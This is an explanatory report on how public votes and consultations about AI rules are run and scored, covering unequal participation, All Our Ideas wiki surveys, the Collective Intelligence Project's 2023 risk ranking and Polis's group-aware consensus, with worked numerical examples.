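In a hypothetical vote of 100 people, 10 enthusiasts cast 90 votes each and the other 90 people cast 10 each. Each group casts 900 votes, so a tenth of the voters cast half the votes. One of the rules put to the vote is "A chatbot should never give medical advice." If everyone voted on it, 80% of the enthusiasts and 40% of the others would agree. That is 8 enthusiasts and 36 others, or 44% of all voters.

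The result depends on who sees the rule. The table is for a convener who offers either 90 statements or only 10. With 10, everyone finishes the list and the enthusiasts have to stop at 10 votes.

| What participants see | Enthusiasts voting on the rule | Others voting on the rule | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 statements, including the rule | 10 | 90 | 44% |
| 90 statements in random order | 10 | About 10 | About 60% |
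| 90 statements in a fixed order, rule among the first 10 | 10 | 90 | 44% |
| 90 statements in a fixed order, rule among the last 80 | 10 | 0 | 80% |

The same 100 people, with the same opinions, reject the rule in two cases and approve it in the other two. When statements appear in a fixed order, the enthusiasts have little influence on the early ones and decide all the later ones. If the convener shows its own seed statements first, this puts ideas that participants add during the vote at a disadvantage.

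For the random order, the shift in the result equals the enthusiasts' share of the votes minus their share of the voters, multiplied by the difference in agreement between the two groups. Here that is (50% − 10%) × 40 points, or 16 points, which moves the result from 44% to 60%. If only 50% of the enthusiasts agreed with the rule, the shift would be 4 points, from 41% to 45%, and the rule would still fail. If both groups agreed with the rule at the same rate, unequal voting would not shift the result.

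Unequal voting changes a result only when the most active voters hold different opinions from the rest and the result is close enough for the difference to matter. Conveners can check this by comparing how heavy and light voters answered the same statement. The check doesn't work for statements that only heavy voters reached. Keeping the list of statements short or shuffling it helps avoid this.

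### Who joins and who stays away

Counting every participant equally doesn't correct for the absence of people who never joined. The largest body of evidence on them comes from in-person meetings. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 California cities. For the years from 2018, they matched public commenters' names to voter records and addresses to property records. About one registered voter in a thousand speaks at a meeting in a given year.

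| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| White and non-Hispanic | 62.3% | 45.9% |
| Democrats | 53.7% | 48.2% |
| Homeowners | 74.0% | 70.3% |

The difference in race is by far the largest. The researchers could match only about 70% of names, and had more trouble with names of African origin, but this can't explain much of the gap, because they estimated from names alone that 74% of matched speakers and 70% of unmatched ones were white and non-Hispanic. The real gap with the public may be wider than the table shows, since registered voters are not themselves representative of the population. Most speakers also spoke at more than one meeting.

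Moving participation online may bring in more people of the kind who already take part, rather than a more representative group. During the pandemic, most of the cities let people speak to the council by video or telephone from 2020, and many later withdrew the option at different times. Martin and Venugopal compared speakers before and after, and found that ending remote access reduced their number but did not clearly change who they were, apart from some change in their ages. The effect on an anonymous vote could be different, because clicking "agree" is much easier than speaking to a council under one's own name.

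Some of the people who don't take part in online votes have never heard of them. Better Reykjavik is a website where residents of Iceland's capital propose and vote on ideas for the city. A survey described in *Online tools for public engagement* (2016) found that 43% of residents with a university education had heard of it, but only 16% of those with only primary schooling. Even if everyone who had heard of the site were equally likely to use it, university graduates would be 2.7 times as likely to take part as people with only primary schooling. Participants are more often university-educated, well paid and between 36 and 55, according to an evaluation cited in *Online platforms of public participation* (2020).

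Participation was even more uneven by occupation in a French consultation on AI. CIANum, the country's advisory council on AI and digital technology, ran an open online questionnaire in December 2025 and January 2026 that drew 6,122 responses (*Digital Technology is a Collective Matter*, 2026). Managers and senior professionals made up 45% of respondents, and manual workers 0.4%, or about 24 people. If all of those workers had changed their answer to a question, the overall result would have moved by less than half a percentage point. The council acknowledged the bias and said it would not rely only on online consultations in future, but it still planned to base its 2026 recommendations on the results.

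When governments ask for written comments, even fewer people respond. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined three consultations on AI policy. Australia received 510 comments, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. That is roughly one comment per 50,000 Australians, one per million Americans and one per 700,000 Colombians. None of the governments publicised its consultation widely.

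The respondents also differed by country. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments but only 36% of the published Australian ones, and 57.5% of Colombia's respondents came from academia. The American consultation was about whether developers should release the weights of powerful models (the numbers needed to run a copy), and its anonymous commenters strongly favoured open-source AI. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that those who answer such calls tend to be policy insiders who already know how to influence governments.

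The direction of the bias varies. Make.org's votes came disproportionately from older people, the Moral Machine attracted mostly young, college-educated men, and half of Recursive Public's international group worked in or around AI. The bias depends on where people found the link, so a convener can't assume that an open vote on AI will lean towards the young or towards enthusiasts.

Prior experience with AI may matter more than any of these traits, because it is closely related to the question. About 60% of the recruited participants in Meta's 2023 forum had used ChatGPT before, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024). Where users and non-users disagreed, non-users were generally more cautious and much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. The gaps generally narrowed after discussion, as both groups moved towards each other.

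An open vote could easily miss most people who have never used a chatbot. Suppose 60% of a population has used one, and 55% of users but only 35% of non-users would allow chatbots to swear. Overall support is 47%, but if 95% of voters are users, the vote would show 54% support. An open vote also usually involves no discussion that might bring the two groups' views closer together.

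## Ranking ideas by choosing between pairs

Participants in an online vote judge very different numbers of ideas, and most participants never see most of the ideas. Salganik and Levy designed the wiki survey, the method behind All Our Ideas, to produce a complete ranking from such incomplete data. The Collective Intelligence Project used the method in June 2023 to rank Americans' concerns about AI.

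### How a wiki survey works

Salganik and Levy wanted a survey that was *greedy*, *collaborative* and *adaptive*. A greedy survey accepts as many or as few answers as each person wants to give. A collaborative survey lets respondents add answers for later respondents to judge. An adaptive survey uses the votes so far to choose what to ask next. An older experiment on what people value in a job was part of the motivation. When researchers offered five answers, almost everyone chose one of them, but when they asked an open question, nearly 60% gave an answer that wasn't on the list.

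In October 2010, for example, the New York City Mayor's Office began a sustainability survey with 25 ideas of its own, such as making big buildings more energy-efficient. It asked respondents which of two ideas was better for creating "a greener, greater New York City". Over almost four months, 1,436 respondents gave 31,893 responses. They also suggested 464 ideas. The office rejected those it considered inappropriate or duplicates and added the other 244, bringing the total to 269.

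Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from respondents or from community meetings whose suggestions the office entered later. The highest-scoring idea was "Keep NYC's drinking water clean by banning fracking in NYC's watershed". Staff said they would have written something vaguer about protecting the watershed. Another high-scoring idea, plugging docked ships into the electricity grid, involved both energy and freight, which the office handled separately.

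On average, the public's ideas scored lower than the seed ideas. But the public submitted far more ideas, and their scores varied more, so they included many of the best and some of the worst. The same thing happened in a survey on education by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, where respondents wrote seven of the top ten ideas.

With 269 ideas there are 36,046 possible pairs, and New Yorkers cast only about 26,700 usable votes, so the average pair got less than one vote. If All Our Ideas chose pairs purely at random, ideas that arrived in the final month would end up with far fewer votes than the seed ideas. It therefore favours pairs that have had few votes. A pair with no votes is normally five times as likely to come up as a pair with four.

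About a tenth of the New York responses were "I can't decide". The analysis excludes these and the vote immediately after each one, so that nobody can skip pairs until a favourite idea appears and have that vote count. The scores therefore don't reflect when a respondent likes two ideas equally.

### From clicks to scores

Salganik and Levy's analysis starts from an imaginary table with a row for each respondent, a column for each idea, and a number in each cell for how much that person values that idea. Nobody can observe these numbers, but they affect what people click. If a person values two ideas equally, the chance of picking either is 50%. The chance of picking the better-liked idea is 84% if the values differ by 1, and 98% if they differ by 2. These percentages come from the normal distribution, or bell curve, and statisticians write them as Φ(difference), so Φ(1) is 0.84. A computer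 then searches for values that would make the recorded clicks likely.

Most of the table has to be filled in from other people's answers. For New York, it had about 376,000 cells, and roughly nine in ten were for ideas the respondent had never seen. The model assumes that people's values for an idea follow a bell curve, and it fills each empty cell by drawing from that curve. It doesn't use the person's other choices, so somebody who picked every cycling idea on offer gets the same estimate for an unseen idea about bike racks as somebody who rejected them all.

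Salganik and Levy point out that the model's estimates can be wrong when some groups vote more than others. Suppose vegans love bicycles, everyone else hates them, and vegans vote more. Vegans will then cast most of the votes on "more bike racks in Manhattan", and the model will wrongly estimate that many non-vegans who never saw the idea like it. Estimates for ideas added late can be wrong in a similar way if the people who vote in the last month differ from those who voted in the first.

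The last step turns the table into one score per idea, which is the chance that it would beat a randomly chosen rival for a randomly chosen respondent:

score of idea i = 100 × (sum of Φ(value of i − value of k)) ÷ (J × (K − 1))

Here J is the number of respondents and K the number of ideas. The sum runs over every respondent and every rival idea k, using that respondent's own values. Take two people, Ana and Ben, and three ideas:

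| | Ana's value | Ben's value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 57 |
| Idea 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 63 |
| Idea 3 | −1 | 0 | 30 |

Ana's value for idea 1 is 1 higher than her value for idea 2 and 2 higher than her value for idea 3, so her chance of picking idea 1 is 0.84 over idea 2 and 0.98 over idea 3. Ben's value for idea 1 is 1 lower than his value for idea 2 and 0.5 lower than his value for idea 3, so his chances are 0.16 and 0.31. The average of these four chances is 0.57, which gives idea 1 a score of 57.

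Idea 1's score of 57 does not mean that 57% of people support it. Ana likes the idea best and Ben likes it least, but the score doesn't show this disagreement. It also doesn't show whether either of them approves of the idea. If both thought all three ideas were terrible, we could subtract 10 from every value in the table and the scores would stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between values. The scores in any wiki survey average 50, however good or bad the ideas are.

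An idea's score also depends on the other ideas in the survey. If someone replaced idea 3 with an idea that Ana and Ben both valued at 2, idea 1 would drop from 57 to 29, even though neither had changed their mind about it. Scores from different surveys therefore can't be compared.

The full analysis took about 36 hours per survey on a fast desktop computer of the time, too slow for a results page that updates after every click, so the website uses 100 × (wins + 1) ÷ (wins + losses + 2). This is roughly the percentage of its contests that an idea has won. In the New York and OECD surveys, the two scores had a correlation of about 0.95. But the quick version counts every vote equally, so a person who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once. The full analysis gives every respondent one row, and heavy voters have extra influence only through the cells that the model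 fills in. The quick version also gives an idea the same credit for beating a popular rival as for beating an unpopular one.

### Americans rank their concerns about AI

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) gives the fullest account of the 2023 exercise. The organisation recruited 1,000 participants who matched the census on age, gender, income and region, and told them that the results would inform decisions at leading AI companies. For two weeks, participants chose between endings to a sentence about keeping the public safe from AI, whose opening ended with "I want to make sure…"

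The project aimed to find out which risks OpenAI and others should test their models for. Divya Siddarth, one of its founders, explained in the OpenAI Forum's *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023) that researchers can't simply ask people what tests they would design. Her team asked about risks instead, after working out which tests might follow from the likely answers. The team used this work to write 92 seed statements. Participants added another 44 that passed moderation, for a total of 136.

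All of the top five came from participants. The table gives the five highest and five lowest statements in shortened form.

| "I want to make sure…" | Score |
|---|---|
| people fully understand AI and don't over-rely on it | 67 |
| there is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| AI has controls to check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and refuse harmful questions | 64 |
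| AI is used to help people, not hurt them | 64 |
| nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |
| people don't get too attached to chatbots as friends or partners | 37 |
| the model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
| AI is regulated like nuclear weapons, because it is dangerous | 35 |
| AI models are as free to speak as people are | 33 |
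| regulations and disclaimers go, and AI can "run wild" | 20 |

The Collective Intelligence Project describes its score as based on the ratio of wins to losses, but the numbers make much more sense as the website's quick score, in which 67 means about two wins for every loss and 20 means one win for every four losses. As a literal ratio, 67 would mean 67 wins for every loss.

The organisation concluded that people want regulation and "reject the 'Wild West'". The second-highest and lowest-ranked statements support this, but the third-lowest called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons. Participants seem to have preferred a general call for enough regulation over either extreme. Hardly anyone would defend letting AI run wild, so that statement's low ranking doesn't show what Americans think of a moderate argument against regulation, such as that strict rules would keep small companies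 out of the market.

It also sorted the statements into 15 categories and found that people cared more about good governance than about any particular risk. Oversight, understanding and governance ranked highest, and fear of overbearing regulation ranked lowest. A few differently worded statements could have changed this order, because the lowest category had only three statements and oversight and understanding had five each. The result for governance is more reliable because that category had 32 statements.

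Some of the winning statements are hard to use. The top one combines a wish for public understanding of AI with a warning against over-reliance. The Collective Intelligence Project took it as evidence about over-reliance and recommended that companies test for it, but voters may have chosen it mainly because they wanted to understand AI better. The fourth, that AI should help people and not hurt them, is too general for a developer to test.

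Wording may also explain one of the low scores. The statement that a model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with seems to be missing the word "not". If voters saw it in that form, they were rejecting a flattering chatbot. If someone dropped the word only when copying out the results, voters considered flattery less important than other problems.

### The roundtable and OpenAI's response

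Participants could volunteer to discuss the results with OpenAI. The Collective Intelligence Project contacted the first few who did, spoke to them for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were serious, and chose six. One woman who used ChatGPT daily compared it to GPS, which she said had left people unable to find their way without it, and feared the same would happen to critical thinking. Another participant learned during the meeting that he couldn't teach a chatbot new traits just by talking to it. These conversations help explain what people might have meant by over-reliance, but six early volunteers from a recruited sample can't show how common the worry is.

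The final report recommended that companies monitor the effects of their models after release, test for over-reliance, show that they enforce their usage policies, share data on how people use AI, explain the technology better and give the public more ways to contribute.

OpenAI replied that it had already discussed over-reliance in its documentation for GPT-4, and agreed that the problem needed more thorough testing. It listed existing programmes and said it was committed to research in line with the recommendations. Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley* noted that the reply set out no specific steps. Readers of OpenAI's own forum had been led to expect more a few weeks earlier, when Andresen (2023) wrote in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* that the ranking would inform model tests and the criteria for releasing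 models.

OpenAI also said it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. The Collective Intelligence Project did not say whether the ranking included their votes. If it did, the ranking mixes a recruited sample with self-selected users. Saffron Huang, the project's other founder, had warned in the OpenAI Forum talk that asking only users might reach "the most enthusiastic people in the room".

A later ranking was more clearly linked to policy. A state working group in New Jersey used language models to produce 96 statements about AI's effects on jobs, and more than 2,200 of the state's private-sector workers ranked them in August 2024. According to the Citizens Foundation's *From 2,200 Worker Voices to AI Policy* (2025), the group then used AI to generate about 2,500 policy proposals, some from the workers' top concerns and others from separate automated research. It picked eight priority areas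 that appeared in both and cut the proposals to 40. The state's recommendations included more training in AI skills. It is hard to tell how much the vote contributed, because the same eight areas also came up in the automated research.

### How firm the 2023 ranking is

The top five statements are only four points apart. The Collective Intelligence Project published neither vote totals nor margins of error. As a rough estimate, if its participants voted as often as New Yorkers did, each statement appeared in about 270 contests on average. A score of 65 would then have a margin of error of nearly six points either way. So we can be confident that people preferred the top five statements to the bottom five, but not that they preferred the one about over-reliance to the one about regulation, or that either belonged in the top five. Reducing the margin to one point would take almost 9,000 contests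 per statement.

Statements added by participants took all five top places in the final ranking. If the order had been random, the chance of this would have been about 0.3%. These statements may have expressed what people cared about better than the seeds did, as in New York. But they probably also had fewer votes, since they joined later, and if they had far fewer, luck would have given them extreme scores more often. A statement that wins its first three contests, for example, gets a score of 80 from the website's formula, well above anything in the final ranking. The number of votes for each statement would help to show whether the gap was large enough to matter.

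Salganik and Levy suggested testing a wiki survey by checking whether similar ideas get similar scores. The 2023 results allow a small version of this test. A statement about AI that spreads misinformation came 8th, while one about using AI for disinformation came 35th. Two statements about checking for harms after a model's release came 22nd and 33rd. Scores in the middle of a ranking are often close together, so these gaps may amount to only a few points, but a developer still shouldn't read much into a difference of 20 places.

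Similar statements can also change each other's scores. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives an example with 100 voters, adapted here to AI rules. Suppose 62 would rather have AI companies publish their safety tests than pay for the harm they cause, and 38 prefer the reverse. Then someone adds a weaker version of the second idea, that companies should pay for *some* of the harm. Everyone likes it less than the original, but the 38 still prefer it to publishing tests.

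| | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety tests | 62 | 62 |
| Pay for harm | 38 | 69 |
| Pay for some harm | – | 19 |

"Pay for harm" now wins because it beats its weaker copy every time, even though nobody has changed their mind and 62 of the 100 still prefer publishing safety tests. The score behaves like a *Borda count*, a voting method that gives an idea a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), this method "badly violates" the principle that adding a near-copy shouldn't change the result.

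Near-copies are common when people vote on statements. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) examined 2,581 small votes in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. In 36.5% of them, all five people ranked some pair of statements next to each other, about twice as often as would happen with random rankings. Among pairs that at least four of the five people ranked side by side, removing one of the two statements left the outcome unchanged for 71% of pairs under the Borda count and 85% under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices.

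In a pool of 136 statements, a single copy matters much less. A statement with a score of 65 would gain about a quarter of a point from one weaker copy that it always beat. Ten such copies would add more than two points, enough to reorder the top five. If people liked the copies as much as the original, ten of them would instead lower its score by about a point, because it would win only half its contests against them.

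Conveners can limit the damage by removing duplicates, as New York and the Collective Intelligence Project both did, or by ignoring votes between near-copies. In the example above, ignoring those votes would put "Pay for harm" back on 38. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes giving less weight to options that closely resemble others. The paper is about training models on human ratings, where the standard method also ranks answers by how often they win. In a test with simulated raters, adding near-copies to a set of descriptions of Paris changed the favourite topic from romance to art. With the weights applied, adding them barely changed the ratings.

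Moderators can make a ranking more reliable by removing duplicates, but they can also remove opinions. The Collective Intelligence Project rejected statements it thought nobody could act on, such as "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." This was reasonable for a list of risks to test, since OpenAI can't test a model for whether it should exist. But it means the ranking can't show where opposition to AI would have ranked. In Make.org's open vote a year later, 49% of those who voted on a proposal to stop using AI agreed with it, so such opposition is not always marginal. The 2023 ranking therefore shows which safeguards people put first on the assumption that AI development continues.

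Choosing between pairs suits questions about priorities, such as which risks a company with limited time for testing should tackle first. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) cautions that the format may not be useful when options can have equal weight and choosing one doesn't mean giving up another. Many rules for AI models are like this. A constitution can require both honesty and respect for privacy, and a low score for privacy would show only that people usually preferred other rules. To find out whether people would accept the rule at all, a convener has to ask them about it on its own, as Polis does.

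## Finding rules that opposed groups both accept

A chatbot will serve people who disagree about how it should behave, so a rule that only the larger side likes may cause trouble. Polis groups participants by how they vote, then finds statements that every group supports. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain the method, which several of them helped build.

Their main example is vTaiwan's 2015 consultation on how Taiwan should regulate Uber. The organisers invited drivers and passengers, and paid for Facebook posts to reach other people. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed about half of these as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. After the software also dropped everyone who cast fewer than seven votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained.

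### From votes to opinion groups

Polis stores votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average participant in the Uber consultation voted on about 5% of the statements.

Polis fills each empty cell with the statement's average vote. If 60 people agreed with a statement, 20 disagreed and 20 passed, the average is 0.4, and everyone who never saw the statement gets 0.4. This makes people who voted only a few times look average on almost everything. To correct for this, Polis moves them further from the average, multiplying their distance by the square root of (all statements ÷ statements they voted on). Somebody who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far out.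 Small and colleagues call their treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc". They also found a bug that counted removed statements as ones people had voted on, which weakened the correction in heavily moderated conversations.

Each participant now has a row of numbers (98 in the Uber case), which Polis reduces to two with *principal component analysis*. This technique finds the combination of statements on which participants differ most, then a second, unrelated combination that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. Each person's scores on the two combinations give their position on a flat map. In Taiwan, the first combination separated supporters of Uber from opponents and accounted for 22% of the variation in votes. The second mostly reflected attitudes to regulation and accounted for 6.2%. The map therefore left out almost 72% of the variation. Some of that was probably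 random, but two people close together on the map could still disagree about a lot.

Polis finds groups by picking some central points, then repeatedly assigning each person to the nearest point and moving each point to the middle of the people assigned to it, until little changes. It tries this with two to five groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and clearly separated groups. It switches to a different number only after that number has come out best four times in a row, so that the map doesn't keep changing while people are voting.

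Polis then picks statements that distinguish each group from the others. It divides the rate of agreement inside the group by the rate among everyone else, and gives more weight to differences that are unlikely to be due to chance. If 90% of a group and 30% of everyone else agree with a statement, the ratio is 3. If a group has no such statements, the software looks for ones that the group's members are unusually likely to reject. In Taiwan, one group stood out for worrying about passenger safety and unfair competition with taxis, and the other for saying that Uber's service was better.

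The calculation doesn't use the wording of statements, so it works in any language. It also doesn't use anyone's age, religion or party, so a convener can find unexpected divisions without collecting sensitive information. But Polis can only find divisions that appear in votes on the statements. For example, blind users may share a need that no statement mentions. If they vote like everybody else on the other issues, the software will scatter them across the groups.

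### How group-aware consensus works

*Group-aware consensus* is a score that measures agreement with a statement across all the groups. For each group, Polis estimates the rate of agreement as (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2), then multiplies the rates together. The extra 1 and 2 set the rate to one half when nobody in the group has voted. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. Anthropic used this score to choose statements for its publicly written constitution.

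Suppose 1,000 people vote on rules for a chatbot and Polis sorts them into groups of 700 and 300. Statement A is "A chatbot should refuse all questions about illegal drugs." Statement B is "A chatbot should explain the risks when it answers questions about illegal drugs."

| | Agreement in group of 700 | Agreement in group of 300 | Agreement overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
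| Statement A | 95% | 40% | 78.5% | 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 |
| Statement B | 78% | 76% | 77.4% | 0.78 × 0.76 = 0.59 |

A simple count puts A slightly ahead, even though most of the smaller group don't support it. Group-aware consensus puts B well ahead. Group size has almost no effect on the group-aware score. If the smaller group had only 30 members, A would still score about 0.38, although 93% of all voters would support it.

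The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, defends this in *Group Informed Consensus* as protection against the "tyranny of the majority". It wants a small group that is united against a statement to be able to keep that statement's score low. It prefers options that 70 to 80% of every group would support to options that a couple of large groups could push through.

The same feature gives small groups something close to a veto. Whether that is fair depends on what happens when no rule passes. If the chatbot already answers questions about drugs freely, people who like it that way lose nothing when A fails, while the 700 are left with a chatbot they don't want.

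The score also doesn't help a minority get its own rule. Suppose the 300 are people with chronic illnesses who want detailed answers about medication. If 95% of them support such a rule but only 30% of the 700 do, it scores 0.29, even lower than A. A developer that adopted only high-scoring rules would not adopt this one, however reasonable it was.

A rule that nobody cares much about may also score highly. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that meaningful consensus depends on how important an issue is to people as well as how many approve. Polis did not record importance when Small and colleagues described it, though they planned to let participants mark a statement as important to them.

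Statements that both sides accept can still be specific. In Taiwan, both sides of the debate over Uber wanted its drivers to have liability insurance, which a government can enforce. Different wording also revealed agreement on subjects that had seemed divisive. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they did not dispute that taxi services could improve. A survey with a fixed list of questions could easily have included only the claim about manners.

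### When the number of groups changes the winner

Because the score multiplies the groups' support rates together, it tends to fall as the number of groups rises. A rule with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups, 0.51 with three, 0.41 with four and 0.33 with five. Scores from votes with different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable, and a fixed pass mark would be stricter in votes with more groups. A convener could fix this by taking the square root for two groups, the cube root for three, and so on, which returns all four scores to 0.80.

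The order of the statements can also change, which is a more serious problem that taking roots doesn't fix. Suppose Polis divides the 700 into several smaller groups, each still with 95% support for A and 78% for B.

| Number of groups | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

With five groups, A wins even though nobody has changed their vote, because the larger side's preference for A now counts four times and the smaller side's objection still counts once. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with how the software groups voters.

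Another option is to rank statements by their support in the group that likes them least. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) uses this method in its tests. A would score 40% and B 76% in every row of the table. Its disadvantage is that it ignores the level of support in the other groups, so a statement with 76% support in every group would tie with one that had 76% in one group and 99% in the rest.

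The number of groups that Polis reports is uncertain. The software limits the count to between two and five, and Gelauff found that it reported two groups in 85 of 114 conversations. Polis will normally divide participants into groups even if there is no real gap between their opinions.

The number of groups can also depend on the order in which votes arrive, because the software starts each new calculation from the result of the last one. Gelauff recalculated the groups from scratch on the final votes and got the same number in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in 9. He doesn't argue that his counts are better. Starting from the previous result lets Polis update a live map quickly, but speed no longer matters once voting has closed, and he recommends that conveners analyse the complete data themselves. They could also check whether the same statements come out on top with two,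 three and four groups. If so, the exact number of groups matters much less.

Agreement rates from small votes need particular care because each opinion group may contain few people. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a later vTaiwan vote on AI regulation in which 104 people took part online. The report identified five opinion groups, averaging about 21 people each. Even if those 21 were a random draw from everyone with similar views, a 50% rate of agreement would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Group-aware consensus multiplies the rates from all five groups, so its score carries the error from each.

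As in a wiki survey, statements with few votes can score misleadingly high. If only three people in each of two groups see a new statement and all six agree, it scores 0.64, higher than B's score from 1,000 voters. A convener should therefore set a minimum number of votes per group before reading the ranking.

### What participants get to see

Participants can't choose which statement to vote on next. Polis draws it at random, but some statements have a much better chance than others. Each statement's chance is proportional to this weight:

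weight = [agree rate × (1 − pass rate) × (1 + extremity) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes the statement has received, and the two rates include the same extra 1 and 2 as before. *Extremity* measures how well the statement separates people on the map. The last factor helps new statements. It is 9 with no votes, 3 after ten votes, and approaches 1 as votes accumulate.

The weighting favours agreement over disagreement. Gelauff compared a statement with ten agrees to one with ten disagrees. Their agree rates are 11/12 and 1/12, so after squaring, the first has 121 times the weight of the second if their extremity is the same. After 30 unanimous votes each, the ratio is 961. Most statements are less one-sided. One with nine agrees and one disagree has only about 2.8 times the weight of one with five of each, and a statement that splits the groups regains some of the lost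 weight through its extremity.

Small and colleagues designed the formula to make good use of people's time by showing them statements that might build consensus or help place them on the map. This is sensible when the typical participant casts only 28 votes in a first session. Rarely showing a rule that everybody rejects does little harm if the aim is to find shared rules.

The formula could do more harm when a statement's first voters are unusual. In an open vote, the first ten voters may all come from the same mailing list. If those ten reject a rule, people from other groups will rarely see it, even if they would have liked it. Early passes have a similar effect. The formula also makes Polis less suited to mapping disagreement, because a rule that a group overwhelmingly rejects can reveal as much about the group as one it supports.

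A bug disabled the weights between March 2025 and July 2026, so every statement had the same chance of appearing, as it did before the developers introduced the weights in January 2018. Conveners who used the affected software got a different process from the one that Small and colleagues describe. Gelauff suggests treating the period as a natural experiment. If participants agreed with statements about as often during the bug as before it, the weights probably don't explain why agreement is so common on Polis. Across his conversations, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author had more agrees than disagrees.

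When participants write a statement, Polis automatically records that they agree with it. This is usually a safe assumption, but people may also write a statement to find out what others think. Gelauff estimated authors' views of their own statements from their votes on earlier statements and from how other participants had voted on both the earlier statements and the new one. The method predicted that authors would disagree with their own statements in 18.5% of the 6,980 cases he could assess. Some of these predictions must be wrong, since they rest on other people's voting patterns. One extra vote has little effect on a typical statement with around 80 votes, but more on a statement with only three or four. Conveners can remove the automatic votes before analysing the results.

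### What the convener adds and removes

Conveners wrote a median of 23 seed statements. By the end, these made up 17.6% of all statements in the median conversation. A majority of voters agreed with 70.1% of the seeds, compared with 84.2% of the approved statements that participants wrote. Disagreements made up 29.4% of votes on seeds and 17.0% of votes on participants' statements.

Gelauff can't tell why seeds attract more disagreement. Conveners may deliberately include both sides of an argument, or participants may prefer to write things that others will like. Conveners may also approve the more agreeable suggestions when they moderate. Divisive seeds are useful because Polis can't separate people who agree about everything, but they give the convener some control over which groups appear. If most of the 23 seeds are about political bias, the map will probably divide people by their views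 on that, and a disagreement about privacy may not show up.

In 61% of the conversations, the convener added more statements after voting had started, typically nine. Some of these seem to be corrections. Polis doesn't let conveners edit statements, so they can only fix a mistake by rejecting the original and adding a new version. Gelauff found that 9.8% of the added statements closely resembled one that a participant had already written, while only 0.2% resembled one that a participant wrote later. The new version starts without any votes, and if the convener did more than correct a typo, such as changing "must" to "should", it is a different rule. The exported data don't show which statements replaced which.

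Conveners also rejected about 45% of the 37,366 statements that participants wrote in 112 of the conversations. Large conversations account for much of this. The median rejection rate per conversation was 14% where participants tended to finish the list and 30% where they tended to stop long before the end.

Gelauff examined 1,212 rejected statements that had received at least ten votes from other participants before the convener removed them. Their agreement rate was 9.3 percentage points lower than for other statements in the same conversations with as many votes. Most of the difference came from people passing, and disagreement was not clearly higher. This is what one would expect if conveners mainly remove statements that are confusing or off topic, as the Uber moderators said they did.

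However, this check covers only statements that people could vote on. About half of the conveners whose policy is known used strict moderation. When they rejected a statement at the outset, no votes show whether the public would have supported it. A convener can make such decisions easier to check by publishing its criteria beforehand and the rejected statements afterwards.

### Choosing a list that represents everyone

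Sometimes no rule has much support in every group, and even when one does, a developer may want to know what else people think. Polis also lists the statements with the highest overall agreement, but Halpern and colleagues point out that if 51% of participants support one set of statements and 49% support another, the first set can fill the whole list. Polis shows the statements that distinguish each group partly to avoid this, but its method doesn't guarantee fair representation.

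*Social choice theory*, the mathematical study of voting, offers such guarantees. Halpern and colleagues treat statements as candidates for a committee and "agree" votes as approvals. A committee provides *justified representation* if every large enough group of voters who all approve the same statement includes at least one person who approves one of the chosen statements. With 1,000 voters and five places, a group is large enough if it has at least 200 people. This guarantee is weak, because the other 199 people in a group of 200 might approve none of the chosen statements, so researchers have also defined stricter versions.

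Missing votes make such guarantees difficult. Halpern and colleagues proved that if the software fixes in advance which statements each person will see, the number of voters needed in the worst case can grow with at least the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the number of statements would then require about 2,000 times as many voters. Choosing statements based on earlier votes requires far fewer voters. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a related problem. These results support adapting what voters see, as Polis does, but not Polis's particular formula.

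Halpern and colleagues tested their adaptive method on 13 Polis datasets, assuming that each person voted on 20 statements. It met a strict standard of fair representation in 83% of trials. Picking the most approved statements fell short in 38% of trials, even with everyone's votes on every statement. The researchers had to predict most of those votes because the participants had never cast them. They also removed statements with more than 60% approval, since several datasets contained statements that almost everyone liked, which made representation trivial. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well Polis finds common ground, though the removed statements suggest that common ground often exists.

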